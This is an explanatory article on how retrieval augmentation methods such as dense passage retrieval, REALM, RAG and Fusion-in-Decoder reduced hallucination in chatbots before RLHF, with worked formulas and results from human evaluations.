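# Retrieval augmentation as a remedy for hallucination before RLHF

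## What did hallucination mean before RLHF?

In research on language models, a hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement that is false or has no support in the text the model was working from. In 2020 and 2021, researchers found that chatbots hallucinated less when they looked up documents before replying, a method called retrieval augmentation. Soon afterwards, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the standard way to train chatbots, but chatbots trained this way still invented facts. This may be because they lacked information, because their training rewarded them for answering whether or not they knew the answer, or both. The older research is relevant to this question because it studied chatbots trained without RLHF.

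### How a language model picks up facts

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Training runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a chatbot, the text so far is a conversation *x* and the target is the next message *y* that a human wrote. Training then minimises

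loss = −Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the message. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Nothing in the sum singles out the tokens that carry facts. In "Roosevelt was born in January 1882", a model that expects 1884 does badly on the year and well on everything else.

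Facts still get into the weights, and researchers call what a model can recall without looking anything up its parametric knowledge. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) measured it using what they called closed-book question answering, by analogy with an exam taken without notes. They took T5, a Google model that had learned to fill gaps in web text, trained it further on questions and answers, and then tested it by giving it only the question. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the version with 220 million weights got 29.1% right and the version with 11 billion got 50.1%. They noted as drawbacks that likelihood training (minimising the loss above) does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact, and that a model hallucinated realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

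Models are much more likely to recall a fact that appears often in their training text. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) could check this directly in *NanoKnow* because the small models they studied have a fully public training corpus. For all but the smallest models, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answer appeared in more than fifty documents as on those whose answer appeared in one to five. When they found no answer in the corpus, a model with 1.9 billion weights was right about 1% of the time.

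A model fresh from this initial training continues text, which is not quite the same as answering people, so developers add further stages, known together as post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate example answers, usually with the same loss as before. RLHF adds human judgement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored highly with the reward model. Researchers had earlier developed the technique for simulated robots and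 Atari games, and had used it from 2019 to train models that summarise text, but it had not yet become the usual way to make a chatbot.

### False, unsupported, or both

According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the word "hallucination" first appeared in computer vision, where it meant something desirable, filling in detail that a blurry image lacks. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation then used it for output that departed from a source text. In translation, this meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated, and in summarisation, content that the document did not support.

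That makes hallucination a matter of faithfulness, which is a statement's agreement with the text the model was given. Factuality is agreement with the world, and the two differ whenever the text is wrong or out of date. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) includes a reply from a chatbot that used a stored copy of Wikipedia. The reply called the footballer Thierry Henry the current manager of Monaco, but he had left that job since the copy was collected, so the reply was faithful to its source and false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a model that reads a document placing the 2024 Olympics on Mars. When asked where they took place according to the document, the model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document.

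Work on summarisation also divided hallucinations into two types, a division that later writers kept. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that can't be confirmed or refuted from the source. If an article says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions, contains an extrinsic one, though the claim may still be true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues counted both types in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), using one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. One summary of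 an article about the London mayoral race correctly added the year, 2016, which the article did not give, but called the candidate Zac Goldsmith "Zac Goldwin".

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination assumes a source text. When a chatbot answers an open question with no document attached, an intrinsic hallucination can contradict only the question or the earlier conversation, and every factual sentence in the reply counts as extrinsic by default. The extrinsic category is then useful only if replies are checked against something else. Shuster and colleagues use the world, describing hallucinations as plausible-looking statements that are factually incorrect. Bang and colleagues use the training data, and define an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with it. By their definition, a model whose training ended in 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating when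 it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host. They prefer this definition because a developer can in principle check a model against its own inputs, whereas the truth about the world requires an outside authority and is sometimes disputed. However, the distinction doesn't help a user who gets the wrong city.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that each of these definitions is a choice of what to treat as true, what the model gets to see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might count that reply as a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might not. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*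 (2026) notes that the definition a researcher picks shapes what a benchmark measures. A reported fall in hallucination therefore means little unless we know whether the study checked replies against a text or against the world.

### GPT-3 and BlenderBot

Shuster and colleagues open their paper with an example of hallucination. They gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, a prompt that introduced a helpful, creative and clever AI assistant, then asked about Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor who works on machine learning. GPT-3 generated a biography of a former Korean Go champion who had become a researcher at Google/DeepMind. The biography included contributions to several image-generation methods, co-chair positions at two major conferences, and three awards, each with a year and a venue. Shuster and colleagues sent the text to Cho, who identified the false statements.

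The reply gets the field right. It also has the form of a real academic biography, down to the committee memberships, which makes its errors hard for an outsider to catch. A passage like this scores fairly well on GPT-3's training objective because most of its tokens are the kind that appear in such biographies.

Chatbot makers knew about the problem. In April 2020 Facebook released BlenderBot, which it presented as the largest open-domain chatbot (one meant to talk about anything) to date. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, had trained it on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit and then fine-tuned it on conversations chosen to show personality, knowledge and empathy. Facebook AI's launch post, *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot* (2020), conceded that the models could "hallucinate" knowledge, though rarely. *Recipes* is franker, reporting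 that it was relatively easy to push the models into factual errors. When asked about Wojciech Zaremba, an AI researcher born in Poland, BlenderBot described him as an Italian football player. It described Amon Tobin, a Brazilian electronic musician, as an American singer. A variant that looked things up in Wikipedia got both men right.

Roller and colleagues put the rarity of errors that were easy to provoke down to the way they tested the bot. Paid volunteers began each chat with "Hi!" and kept going for at least 14 turns, mostly on small talk, and the bot tended to change the subject before the conversation went deep. Other people then compared the transcripts and chose the speaker they would rather talk to. BlenderBot came close to human conversation, with 49% of the choices against 51%. The variant that looked things up in Wikipedia did no better, and against Google's chatbot Meena it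 did worse, winning 61% of comparisons while the version without lookup won 75%. The researchers suspected that the conversations seldom called for knowledge, and that the bot sometimes used it needlessly or wrongly. Whatever the reason, tuning a chatbot to win this comparison would have done little to make it more truthful.

Neither model had been through RLHF. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) state in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that they did not fine-tune GPT-3 at all, and BlenderBot learned only by imitating human messages. So RLHF did not create the failure, though it could have made it better or worse later.

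### Three causes of a false statement

The simplest cause of hallucination is missing information. A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so they contain nothing about later events. In 2021 Facebook, now Meta, pointed out that GPT-3 and BlenderBot both placed the American football player Tom Brady on the New England Patriots, although he had by then won a Super Bowl with the Tampa Bay Buccaneers.

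In other cases the model had the information but misused it. One system that Maynez and colleagues tested was given an article naming Sadiq Khan as the likely Labour candidate for mayor of London, and called him a former mayor. Models can also misuse knowledge stored during training. Gu and colleagues took questions from Google searches whose answers they had found in the training corpus, and the 1.9-billion-parameter model answered only about 20% of them correctly from memory. When they put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the figure rose to about 47%. Larger models do better.

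The remaining cause is that the model lacked the information and answered anyway. Bang and colleagues give the example of a request to describe Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong. The model describes a well-known shop with unique collections. Because the shop does not exist, the model had no fact to miss or garble, and the only good reply is some form of abstention, such as "I don't know of such a shop".

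Missing information and answering regardless are hard to separate fully, since a gap in knowledge does no harm until the model answers despite it. Bang and colleagues treat them together, and discuss the failure to abstain as part of what goes wrong when a model lacks knowledge. Liu and colleagues instead want to reserve "hallucination" for a wrong internal picture of the world, and to class confident answers from an uncertain model as errors of incentive. Their formal definition does not quite draw this distinction, because it counts any output that contains a false claim, whether the claim comes from a mistaken belief or a confident guess.

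Still, the distinction matters for the remedy. The training text very probably supported the Brady answer well, so a model would have had little sign that the answer was wrong, and training it to admit doubt might not have helped. For Storyhouse, the training text contained nothing to draw on. The reply about Cho probably combines the causes. GPT-3 must have learned something about him, or about people like him, to get the field right; Shuster and colleagues note that such models often mix up facts between two similar entities. Beyond what it had learned, the model continued in the same confident tone.

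### A grounding problem or a training problem

Two hypotheses follow from this. The first is that fabrication is a grounding problem, where grounding means basing an answer on supplied or retrieved text. Under this hypothesis, the model makes false statements because it lacks the right text when it writes. Supplying that text should then remove the false statements, and any that remain count against the hypothesis.

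On the other, fabrication is a training problem. Ouyang and colleagues blamed made-up facts, among other faults, on the gap between predicting the next token of a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Maynez and colleagues had already observed that likelihood training does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful. Ji and colleagues point out that when human-written reference texts contain details absent from their sources, a model that imitates them can learn to add such details too. A later statistical argument is that grading answers only as right or wrong encourages guessing. If any of these explanations is correct, changing what training rewards should reduce false statements even without giving the model new information.

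The hypotheses can both be partly true, but they lead to different remedies. Retrieval can correct a wrong answer, while training a model to abstain can only remove it. Clumsy training will also remove some right answers, so a fall in false statements has to be judged together with the number of questions the model still answers correctly. Retrieval helps little when no document contains the answer, as with Storyhouse, or when the answer has to be inferred. The grounding hypothesis predicts that GPT-3 would have described Cho correctly with his university web page in the prompt. The training hypothesis predicts that a GPT-3 with the same knowledge and no web page, but rewarded differently, would have said only that he works on machine learning.

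## How does retrieval augmentation work?

In retrieval augmentation, software picks a few passages out of millions and gives them to the chatbot's model along with the conversation. Developers automate this choice because they cannot know in advance which text a conversation will need. Most systems in 2020 and 2021 worked in five steps.

1. Split a collection of documents into short passages.
2. Run each passage through a neural network that turns it into a vector, here a list of several hundred numbers, and store the vectors in an index.
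3. When a question or message arrives, turn it into a vector of the same length.
4. Find the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with it. (To get a dot product, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.)
5. Give those passages, together with the question or conversation, to the generator, which is the language model that writes the answer.

The first two steps happen once, the other three for every message.

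### Finding the passages

The standard version of the first four steps was dense passage retrieval (DPR), which Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) developed at Facebook and described in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. They took the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018, removed tables and lists, and cut the articles into blocks of 100 words, each with its article's title in front. This gave them 21,015,324 passages. They then used two copies of BERT, a Google network that had learned to fill in missing words, as encoders: one turns questions into vectors of 768 numbers, and the other does the same for passages. The match between a question *x* and a passage *z* is

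score(*x*, *z*) = q(*x*) · d(*z*),

where q and d are the two encoders.

A network that read the question and passage together could judge the match better, but it would have to run 21 million times for every question. With a dot product, the passage vectors can be computed in advance and stored in the index. Comparing a question with all of them is still slow, so DPR uses FAISS, an open-source Facebook library that finds the nearest vectors approximately. One of its methods groups the vectors into cells and searches only the cells near the question. On one server, DPR handled 995 questions a second. Beforehand, encoding the passages took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors and building the index took another 8.5 hours, whereas an ordinary keyword index takes about half an hour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches the same two-encoder design.

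To train the encoders, Karpukhin and colleagues used questions paired with a passage that answers them. The loss for one question is

loss = −log [ exp(*s*⁺) / (exp(*s*⁺) + Σ exp(*s*⁻)) ],

where *s*⁺ is the score of the right passage and the sum runs over the scores of wrong ones. It falls when the right passage outscores the others. The wrong passages come almost free: in a batch of 128 questions, the passage that answers one question serves as a wrong passage for the other 127. It also helped to include passages that a keyword search ranks highly but that do not contain the answer. With one such passage per question, the share of questions with an answer among the top five passages rose from 55.8% to 65.8%.

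The baseline was BM25, a formula that scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate its weakness with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which is answered by a passage that calls Sauron a villain and never uses the words "bad guy". On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages from DPR contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on one of the five datasets, SQuAD, where the question writers had the passage in front of them and so tended to reuse its words.

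These figures show a limit on how much retrieval can reduce hallucination. For about a fifth of the Google queries, none of the 20 passages given to the generator would contain the answer. The measure is also lenient, since it counts any passage that contains the answer string, even if the passage doesn't support the answer.

### REALM and learning without labels

Google researchers had shown two months earlier that a retriever can learn without question–passage pairs. In *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020), the training material is ordinary text with names and dates blanked out. The model retrieves documents, uses them to guess the missing words *y*, and averages the guesses:

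p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*z* | *x*) p(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Here *x* is the sentence with the gap, and the sum runs over the retrieved documents. The weight p(*z* | *x*) is exp(score) divided by the total of exp(score) over all documents, so a document with a higher score gets more weight. One test sentence said that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with straightedge and compass because 3 is a ___ prime. BERT alone gave the correct word, "Fermat", a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. With a retrieved passage about the Fermat prime 257, the probability was 1.0, and the weighted average over all eight retrieved documents was 0.129.

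Training raises p(*y* | *x*), and Guu and colleagues work out what this does to the retriever. Each document's score moves in proportion to

*r*(*z*) = p(*z* | *x*) [ p(*y* | *x*, *z*) / p(*y* | *x*) − 1 ].

This is positive for a document that makes the missing words more probable than the average document does and negative for one that makes them less probable, so nobody has to label the right document.

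If the retriever starts out fetching irrelevant text, the model learns to ignore it, and the retriever gets no useful training signal. Guu and colleagues avoided this by first training the retriever to match sentences to the documents they came from. The passage vectors also go out of date whenever training changes the encoder, so they rebuilt the index about every 500 training steps. When they rebuilt it 30 times less often, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 38.2% to 28.7%.

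At its best, REALM answered 40.4% of Natural Questions correctly with 330 million weights, while the 11-billion-weight T5 answered 34.5% closed-book. But REALM answered by copying a span of words from a passage, which made it unsuited to conversation.

### Two ways to combine documents

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) combined DPR with BART, a Facebook model that generates free-form text. BART had about 400 million weights and had been trained to restore corrupted text. They named the combination retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system pairs each retrieved passage with the input and runs BART on each pair separately. Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of combining the resulting predictions.

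RAG-Sequence works out the probability of the whole answer under each document and then adds these up, weighted by document:

p(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ p(*z* | *x*) ∏ p(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *z*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁).

RAG-Token mixes the documents anew at every token:

p(*y* | *x*) ≈ ∏ Σ p(*z* | *x*) p(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *z*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁).

Both formulas sum over the top few documents and take a product over the tokens of the answer. They differ only in the order of these two operations, which determines whether an answer can combine facts from different documents.

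Suppose a user asks when and where the footballer Thierry Henry was born. The retriever returns document A, about Henry, with weight 0.6, and document B, about an older English player, with weight 0.4. (Two documents get these weights when their scores differ by about 0.4.) Document A leads the generator to write "1977, France", and document B leads it to write "1931, England". Assume that each answer is two tokens and that, given either document, the generator assigns probability 1 to that document's token at each position, whatever tokens came before.

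| Answer | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|
| 1977, France | 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| 1931, England | 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| 1977, England | 0 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| 1931, France | 0 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |

RAG-Sequence never mixes the documents, but RAG-Token produces a mixed pair, which neither document supports, with probability 0.48. This happens because RAG-Token still gives document B a weight of 0.4 after writing "1977", although that token could only have come from document A.

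The figure is extreme because of the assumption of certainty. A real generator conditions on the words already written, so after "1977" it may be less likely to continue with "England", even when given document B. A system that always outputs its most probable answer would give "1977, France" under either formula, but with three documents this safeguard can fail. Suppose A has weight 0.4, B has weight 0.3, and a third document C, also with weight 0.3, leads to "1950, England". RAG-Token's most probable answer is then "1977, England", which no document supports, with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

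Mixing documents helps when they concern the same thing. Given the input "Hemingway", RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue that named two of his novels, drawing on one document for *The Sun Also Rises* and on another for *A Farewell to Arms*. Lewis and colleagues found RAG-Token somewhat better at writing such clues and RAG-Sequence slightly better at answering questions. Shuster and colleagues found that RAG-Token hallucinated more than RAG-Sequence in conversation.

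### What is trained and what stays fixed

Lewis and colleagues trained the generator and the question encoder together. They kept the passage encoder fixed, so they didn't have to rebuild the index repeatedly during training, as REALM did. The loss was −log p(*y* | *x*), the same loss BART would have been trained on without retrieval. RAG therefore changed the text available to the model but not the training objective, which makes it a fairly clean test of the grounding hypothesis.

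The loss trains the question encoder through the document weights. RAG-Sequence has the same form as REALM's average, so the same formula for *r*(*z*) applies. If the human answer in the Henry example is "1977, France", then p(*y* | *x*) is 0.6, and *r* is 0.4 for document A and −0.4 for document B, so training raises A's score and lowers B's. The retriever learns to find text that helps reproduce what people wrote, whether or not it is true. If the human answer were wrong, training would favour whichever document agreed with the mistake.

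On Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence scored 44.0% on the development set, against 41.2% when the researchers froze the question encoder as well as the document encoder, and 31.8% when they replaced DPR with BM25. In early experiments on story writing, however, the retriever collapsed and fetched the same documents whatever the input. The generator learned to ignore them, and the system performed like plain BART. Lewis and colleagues suggest that stories may require facts less explicitly, or that long outputs give the retriever too weak a training signal.

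### Were the answers more factual?

Lewis and colleagues tested factuality on clues for Jeopardy, an American quiz show in which contestants hear a factual description and name what it describes. They gave each model the name and had it write the clue. For "Washington", BART wrote that the state has the largest number of counties in the US, which is false. RAG-Token wrote that it is the only US state named after a president. Evaluators compared 452 pairs of clues, one from each model in random order. The researchers asked them to judge whether trusted outside sources supported each clue and encouraged them to look things up, so the test measured factuality rather than faithfulness.

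The evaluators found RAG more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART in 7.1%. They rated both clues good in 11.7% and both poor in 17.7%, and had no majority view on the rest. (The paper's running text puts "both good" at 17%, but the categories add up to 100% only with 11.7%.)

A margin of six to one is large, and the comparison model was also BART, trained on the same clues, so the retrieved text is the most likely explanation. But the comparison doesn't measure how often clues contain mistakes, because the better clue in a pair can still contain one. In more than a sixth of pairs, neither clue was good. The task also suits retrieval unusually well, because the input is the name of something that often has its own Wikipedia article.

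The second experiment tested whether new documents can update a model without retraining. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership positions that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same trained model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", first with an index built from the 2016 Wikipedia and then with one from 2018.

| | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
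|---|---|---|
| 2016 index | 70% | 4% |
| 2018 index | 12% | 68% |

The weights were identical in both runs, so the change in answers came from the documents. A chatbot whose only problem is outdated information, as with Tom Brady's team, would therefore need a newer index rather than retraining. About 30% of the answers were still wrong when the index matched the year. The questions were also easy to look up, with short answers and fixed wording.

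A model that can retrieve still draws on the knowledge stored in its weights. Guu and colleagues had tried a similar swap with REALM, and found that it picked up some new facts but completed "___ is the prime minister of United Kingdom" with "Thatcher" on both the older and the newer Wikipedia. They suspected this was because her name appears very often. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a question from Natural Questions, RAG still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, where a system that can only copy spans from the passages would score zero. Answering from memory is useful when the memory is right, but it also lets the generator add things that no passage supports. Neither RAG formula marks which words came from a document and which from the weights.

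### Fusion-in-Decoder

RAG combines the documents by fixed arithmetic, after the generator has dealt with each one alone. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, let the generator do the combining. Models such as BART and T5 have two halves: an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the output while drawing on those vectors. In Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), the encoder processes each passage separately along with the question, and the decoder then works from all the results at once:

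answer = Decoder( [ Encoder(*x*, *z*₁) ; … ; Encoder(*x*, *z*ₙ) ] ).

Encoding the passages separately saves computation. An encoder relates every token of its input to every other, so the computation needed to encode all the passages as one text would grow with the square of their number. With separate encoding it grows only in proportion to their number, which let Izacard and Grave use 100 passages. Going from 10 passages to 100 raised accuracy by 3.5 points on Natural Questions and by 6 on TriviaQA. Their larger model, with 770 million weights, answered 51.4% of Natural Questions correctly, against 44.5% for RAG. Even with plain BM25 retrieval it reached 44.1%, while T5, with 11 billion weights and no retrieval, reached 36.6%. They estimated that their model and Wikipedia together took up about as much storage as T5.

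In the Henry example, an FiD decoder would have both documents available while writing the second token. It could learn to take a birth year and a country from the same passage, though the architecture does not force it to. The retriever's ranking does not help, because FiD does not use the document weights and, as *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) notes, the order of the passages does not affect the output. Without those weights, the training loss also cannot update the retriever.

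### From questions to conversations

A fixed retriever was good enough for question answering because DPR had already been trained on questions, but conversation is harder. Shuster and colleagues used Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of 22,311 conversations in which one of the two speakers, the "wizard", could consult Wikipedia. In one conversation, the other speaker says that they would love to tour his home and asks which of his songs is the wizard's favourite. "His" refers to Elvis Presley, who was named several messages earlier. A retriever that uses only the last message has little information to search with. One that uses the whole conversation has to pick out the current topic from everything the speakers have mentioned.

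In open-ended conversation, there is also no single right passage to retrieve. Someone who says Thierry Henry is a favourite player and asks "What about you?" is not asking for a particular fact, so a good reply could mention his clubs, his goals or his retirement. *Hindsight* (2021) calls this a one-to-many task and judges retrievers by whether their top ten passages include a suitable one.

Shuster and colleagues measured how often DPR retrieved the gold knowledge, the sentence that the wizard had used. When DPR had been trained only on question answering, its top passage contained that sentence 5.8% of the time, and its top five passages did 13.8% of the time. After DPR was trained on the conversations as part of a RAG system, the figures rose to 28.1% and 36.8%. These figures understate the retriever's usefulness, since another passage may serve just as well.

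FiD-RAG is a hybrid that trains the retriever inside RAG, where the loss can update it, and then pairs it with an FiD generator. With BART as the generator, switching to FiD-RAG raised Knowledge F1, the word overlap between the reply and the gold knowledge, from 22.5 to 30.0 on familiar topics. Human replies score 35.9, since people do not simply recite their source.

RAG-Turn approaches the length of the conversation differently. It retrieves separately for different turns, so that one old topic cannot take over the whole search. Shuster and colleagues tried four versions:

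- Doc-Then-Turn mixes the documents within each turn and then across turns, at every token.
- Doc-Only writes a candidate reply for each turn from that turn's documents, then rescores the candidates and keeps the best.
- Turn-Token and Turn-Sequence pool the documents from all turns and apply the ordinary RAG formulas to the full conversation.

In the main experiments, the system treated the latest message as one turn and everything before it as another.

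Doc-Then-Turn scored about the same as RAG-Sequence on Knowledge F1 (28.0 against 27.9), and its wording was slightly closer to that of the human replies. Including the earlier conversation in the search made a larger difference. When RAG-Sequence searched using only the latest message, its Knowledge F1 fell from 27.9 to 23.3.

### Writing a search query

All these designs turn the conversation into a vector and search a fixed collection. In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) had the model write a search query in words instead. One network writes the query from the conversation, a search engine (Bing) returns pages, and an FiD-style generator writes the reply from them. They preferred a search engine because a home-made index is hard to keep current, can hold only so many documents, and cannot draw on decades of work on ranking search results.

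A search engine is a black box, so the loss on the reply can't be backpropagated through it to improve the query. The query writer therefore needs its own training examples, and the researchers collected 9,633 conversations in which one person could search the web while chatting. These people searched in about 85% of their turns, and Wikipedia accounted for less than 9% of the queries, which suggests a Wikipedia index covers only a small part of what people would look up.

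Komeili and colleagues ran several systems on the same stored snapshot of the web to separate the effect of the query from that of the search engine. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the human replies. The search-engine system scored 16.3, and FiD-RAG scored 17.4, no better than a model without retrieval. A system that wrote a query but looked it up in the vector index scored 17.8, worse than either. So the advantage came from the search engine, not from writing a query. Word overlap with the human replies hardly differed between the systems.

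People can read a written query and see where a search went wrong. In one conversation about a venue called Elsewhere, the model left the name out of its query, and the reply then did not mention the venue.

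## How much did retrieval reduce false statements in conversation?

In 2021, researchers at Facebook published two studies in which people read the replies and judged whether they contained false statements, which perplexity and word overlap do not measure. Shuster and colleagues found that retrieval cut the share of replies containing a false statement from 68.2% to 7.9%. Komeili and colleagues found a fall from 7.1% to 5.3%. Both teams compared versions of BART with about 400 million weights, and Kurt Shuster and Jason Weston worked on both studies, so the difference between the results has little to do with the model or the lab and more to do with the conversations and the judges.

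### Conversations with one informed speaker

Shuster and colleagues trained and tested their models on conversations from *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018). For this dataset, pairs of paid online workers each chatted about one of 1,365 topics, such as Gouda cheese, bowling or Arnold Schwarzenegger. One worker, the apprentice, played a curious learner, and the other, the wizard, had instructions to inform the apprentice about the topic. Before each reply, a keyword search based on the topic and the last two messages retrieved about 61 Wikipedia sentences for the wizard to see. The wizard clicked the sentence most relevant to the reply they had in mind, then wrote it. Wizards also had instructions to make the knowledge fun and engaging, and not simply to parrot it.

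The wizard's click makes the dataset useful because it records the gold knowledge for each reply. In one conversation, the apprentice is a lifeguard. The wizard reads on Wikipedia that lifeguard services in some areas also carry out mountain rescues, and replies that they have heard lifeguards sometimes help with emergencies like that.

Wizards could also click "no sentence used", but they did so in 6.2% of turns. Apprentices asked questions in only 13.9% of their messages, so wizards mostly volunteered facts. A model trained to imitate the wizards learns to volunteer facts too.

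Dinan and colleagues kept 58 topics out of the training data to test models on unfamiliar subjects. Their generative model without access to Wikipedia had a word overlap with the human replies of 17.8 on familiar topics but only 14.0 on unseen ones. For a model that first picked a Wikipedia sentence and then wrote from it, the overlap fell only from 18.9 to 17.3. Shuster and colleagues saw the same pattern, with scores falling less on unseen topics when they used their newer retrievers than when they used BART alone. The grounding hypothesis predicts this, since a model that can look things up depends less on what its training data covered.

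### Knowledge F1

Shuster and colleagues wanted an automatic measure of how much knowledge a reply contains. Comparing it with the human reply is a poor test, because much of the overlap comes from small talk. They compared it with the gold knowledge instead:

Knowledge F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in reply + words in gold knowledge).

Knowledge F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the reply's words that appear in the gold knowledge, and the share of the gold knowledge's words that appear in the reply. Researchers usually multiply it by 100.

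Suppose the gold sentence is "The word armadillo means little armoured one in Spanish", which has nine words. If a model replies "Armadillo means little armored one in Spanish", with the American spelling, six of its seven words match, so its Knowledge F1 is 12/16, or 75 out of 100. The false reply "Armadillo means little armoured one in Portuguese" also has six matching words out of seven and gets the same score. Knowledge F1 shows whether a reply draws on the right passage, but a reply that gets the decisive word wrong can score as high as a true one, and a true fact from some other passage gets no credit.

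BART scored 17.7 without retrieval and 26.0 with it. When Shuster and colleagues skipped the retriever and gave BART the gold sentence, it scored 61.2, which is the ceiling for this generator if the retriever always found the right sentence and nothing else. Retrieval covered only about a fifth of the distance to that ceiling. However, a model that scores 61.2 is copying far more than a person would. The human wizards scored 35.9, and retrieval covered a little under half the distance from BART's original score to theirs. FiD-RAG, at 30.0, covered about two thirds.

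The gold sentence also raised word overlap with the human reply from 21.0 to 39.1 in Komeili and colleagues' table for the same comparison. Some of that rise is automatic, since the human reply was based on the gold sentence.

### Counting the false statements

For the human evaluation, researchers from the same lab judged 100 replies from each model, with the gold text available for comparison. They marked whether each reply was consistent, engaging and knowledgeable, and whether it contained any factual error, which was the paper's measure of hallucination. Having the gold text may also have made them quicker to doubt claims it did not support.

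| Model | Documents | Replies with a false statement | Margin of error (95%) | Engaging replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 0 | 68.2% | ±9.1 points | about 85% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | ±5.8 | about 71% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | ±7.4 | about 77% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | ±5.3 | about 78% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | ±7.8 | about 81% |

Shuster and colleagues describe the reduction as "over 60%", which matches the difference in percentage points between BART and the best model (68.2 − 7.9 = 60.3). The relative reduction is 60.3/68.2, or 88%. Most readers would take "over 60%" as a relative reduction, so the paper's headline figure understates the result.

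The margins in the table are not from the paper. They follow from the usual formula for a share *p* of *n* independent replies,

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ),

with *n* = 100. The true *n* is uncertain. Exactly 100 yes-or-no verdicts would give whole percentages, and 68.2%, 9.6%, 7.9% and 19.8% are not whole. If the judges left some replies out, the largest count that gives 68.2% is 88 replies, 60 of them with a false statement. If some replies received more than one verdict, the number of verdicts could exceed 100, but two verdicts on one reply are not independent evidence about the model.

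The main result still holds. Even with only 88 replies per model, the fall of 60.3 points has a margin of error of about 11 points, so sampling error could not have produced it. The differences between the retrieval models are less certain. FiD-RAG's 1.7-point lead over RAG-Sequence is well within the margin of about 8 points. The gap between RAG-Token's 17.0% and RAG-Sequence's 9.6% is also within the margin, although it is consistent with RAG-Token's ability to mix documents within a sentence.

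FiD-RAG's hallucination rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8% when it received 25 documents instead of 5, an increase larger than the margin of error of about 9 points. More documents make it more likely that the right passage is included, so if missing text were the only problem, the extra documents should have done no harm. But they also add irrelevant passages, and the generator has to select from all of them. Izacard and Grave had found that question answering kept improving up to 100 passages, but in that task one short answer is right and many passages may repeat it, while a conversational reply can draw its facts from any passage.

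### Did the replies become duller?

All the retrieval models were less engaging than BART alone. RAG-Sequence scored lowest, about 14 points below BART. People can find a bot that recites an encyclopedia tiresome, and may enjoy one that invents personal enthusiasms or surprising facts. FiD-RAG with 25 documents recovered some of the lost engagement but made more false statements. On these figures, a developer who tuned a chatbot only for engagement would have chosen BART without retrieval, which made by far the most false statements.

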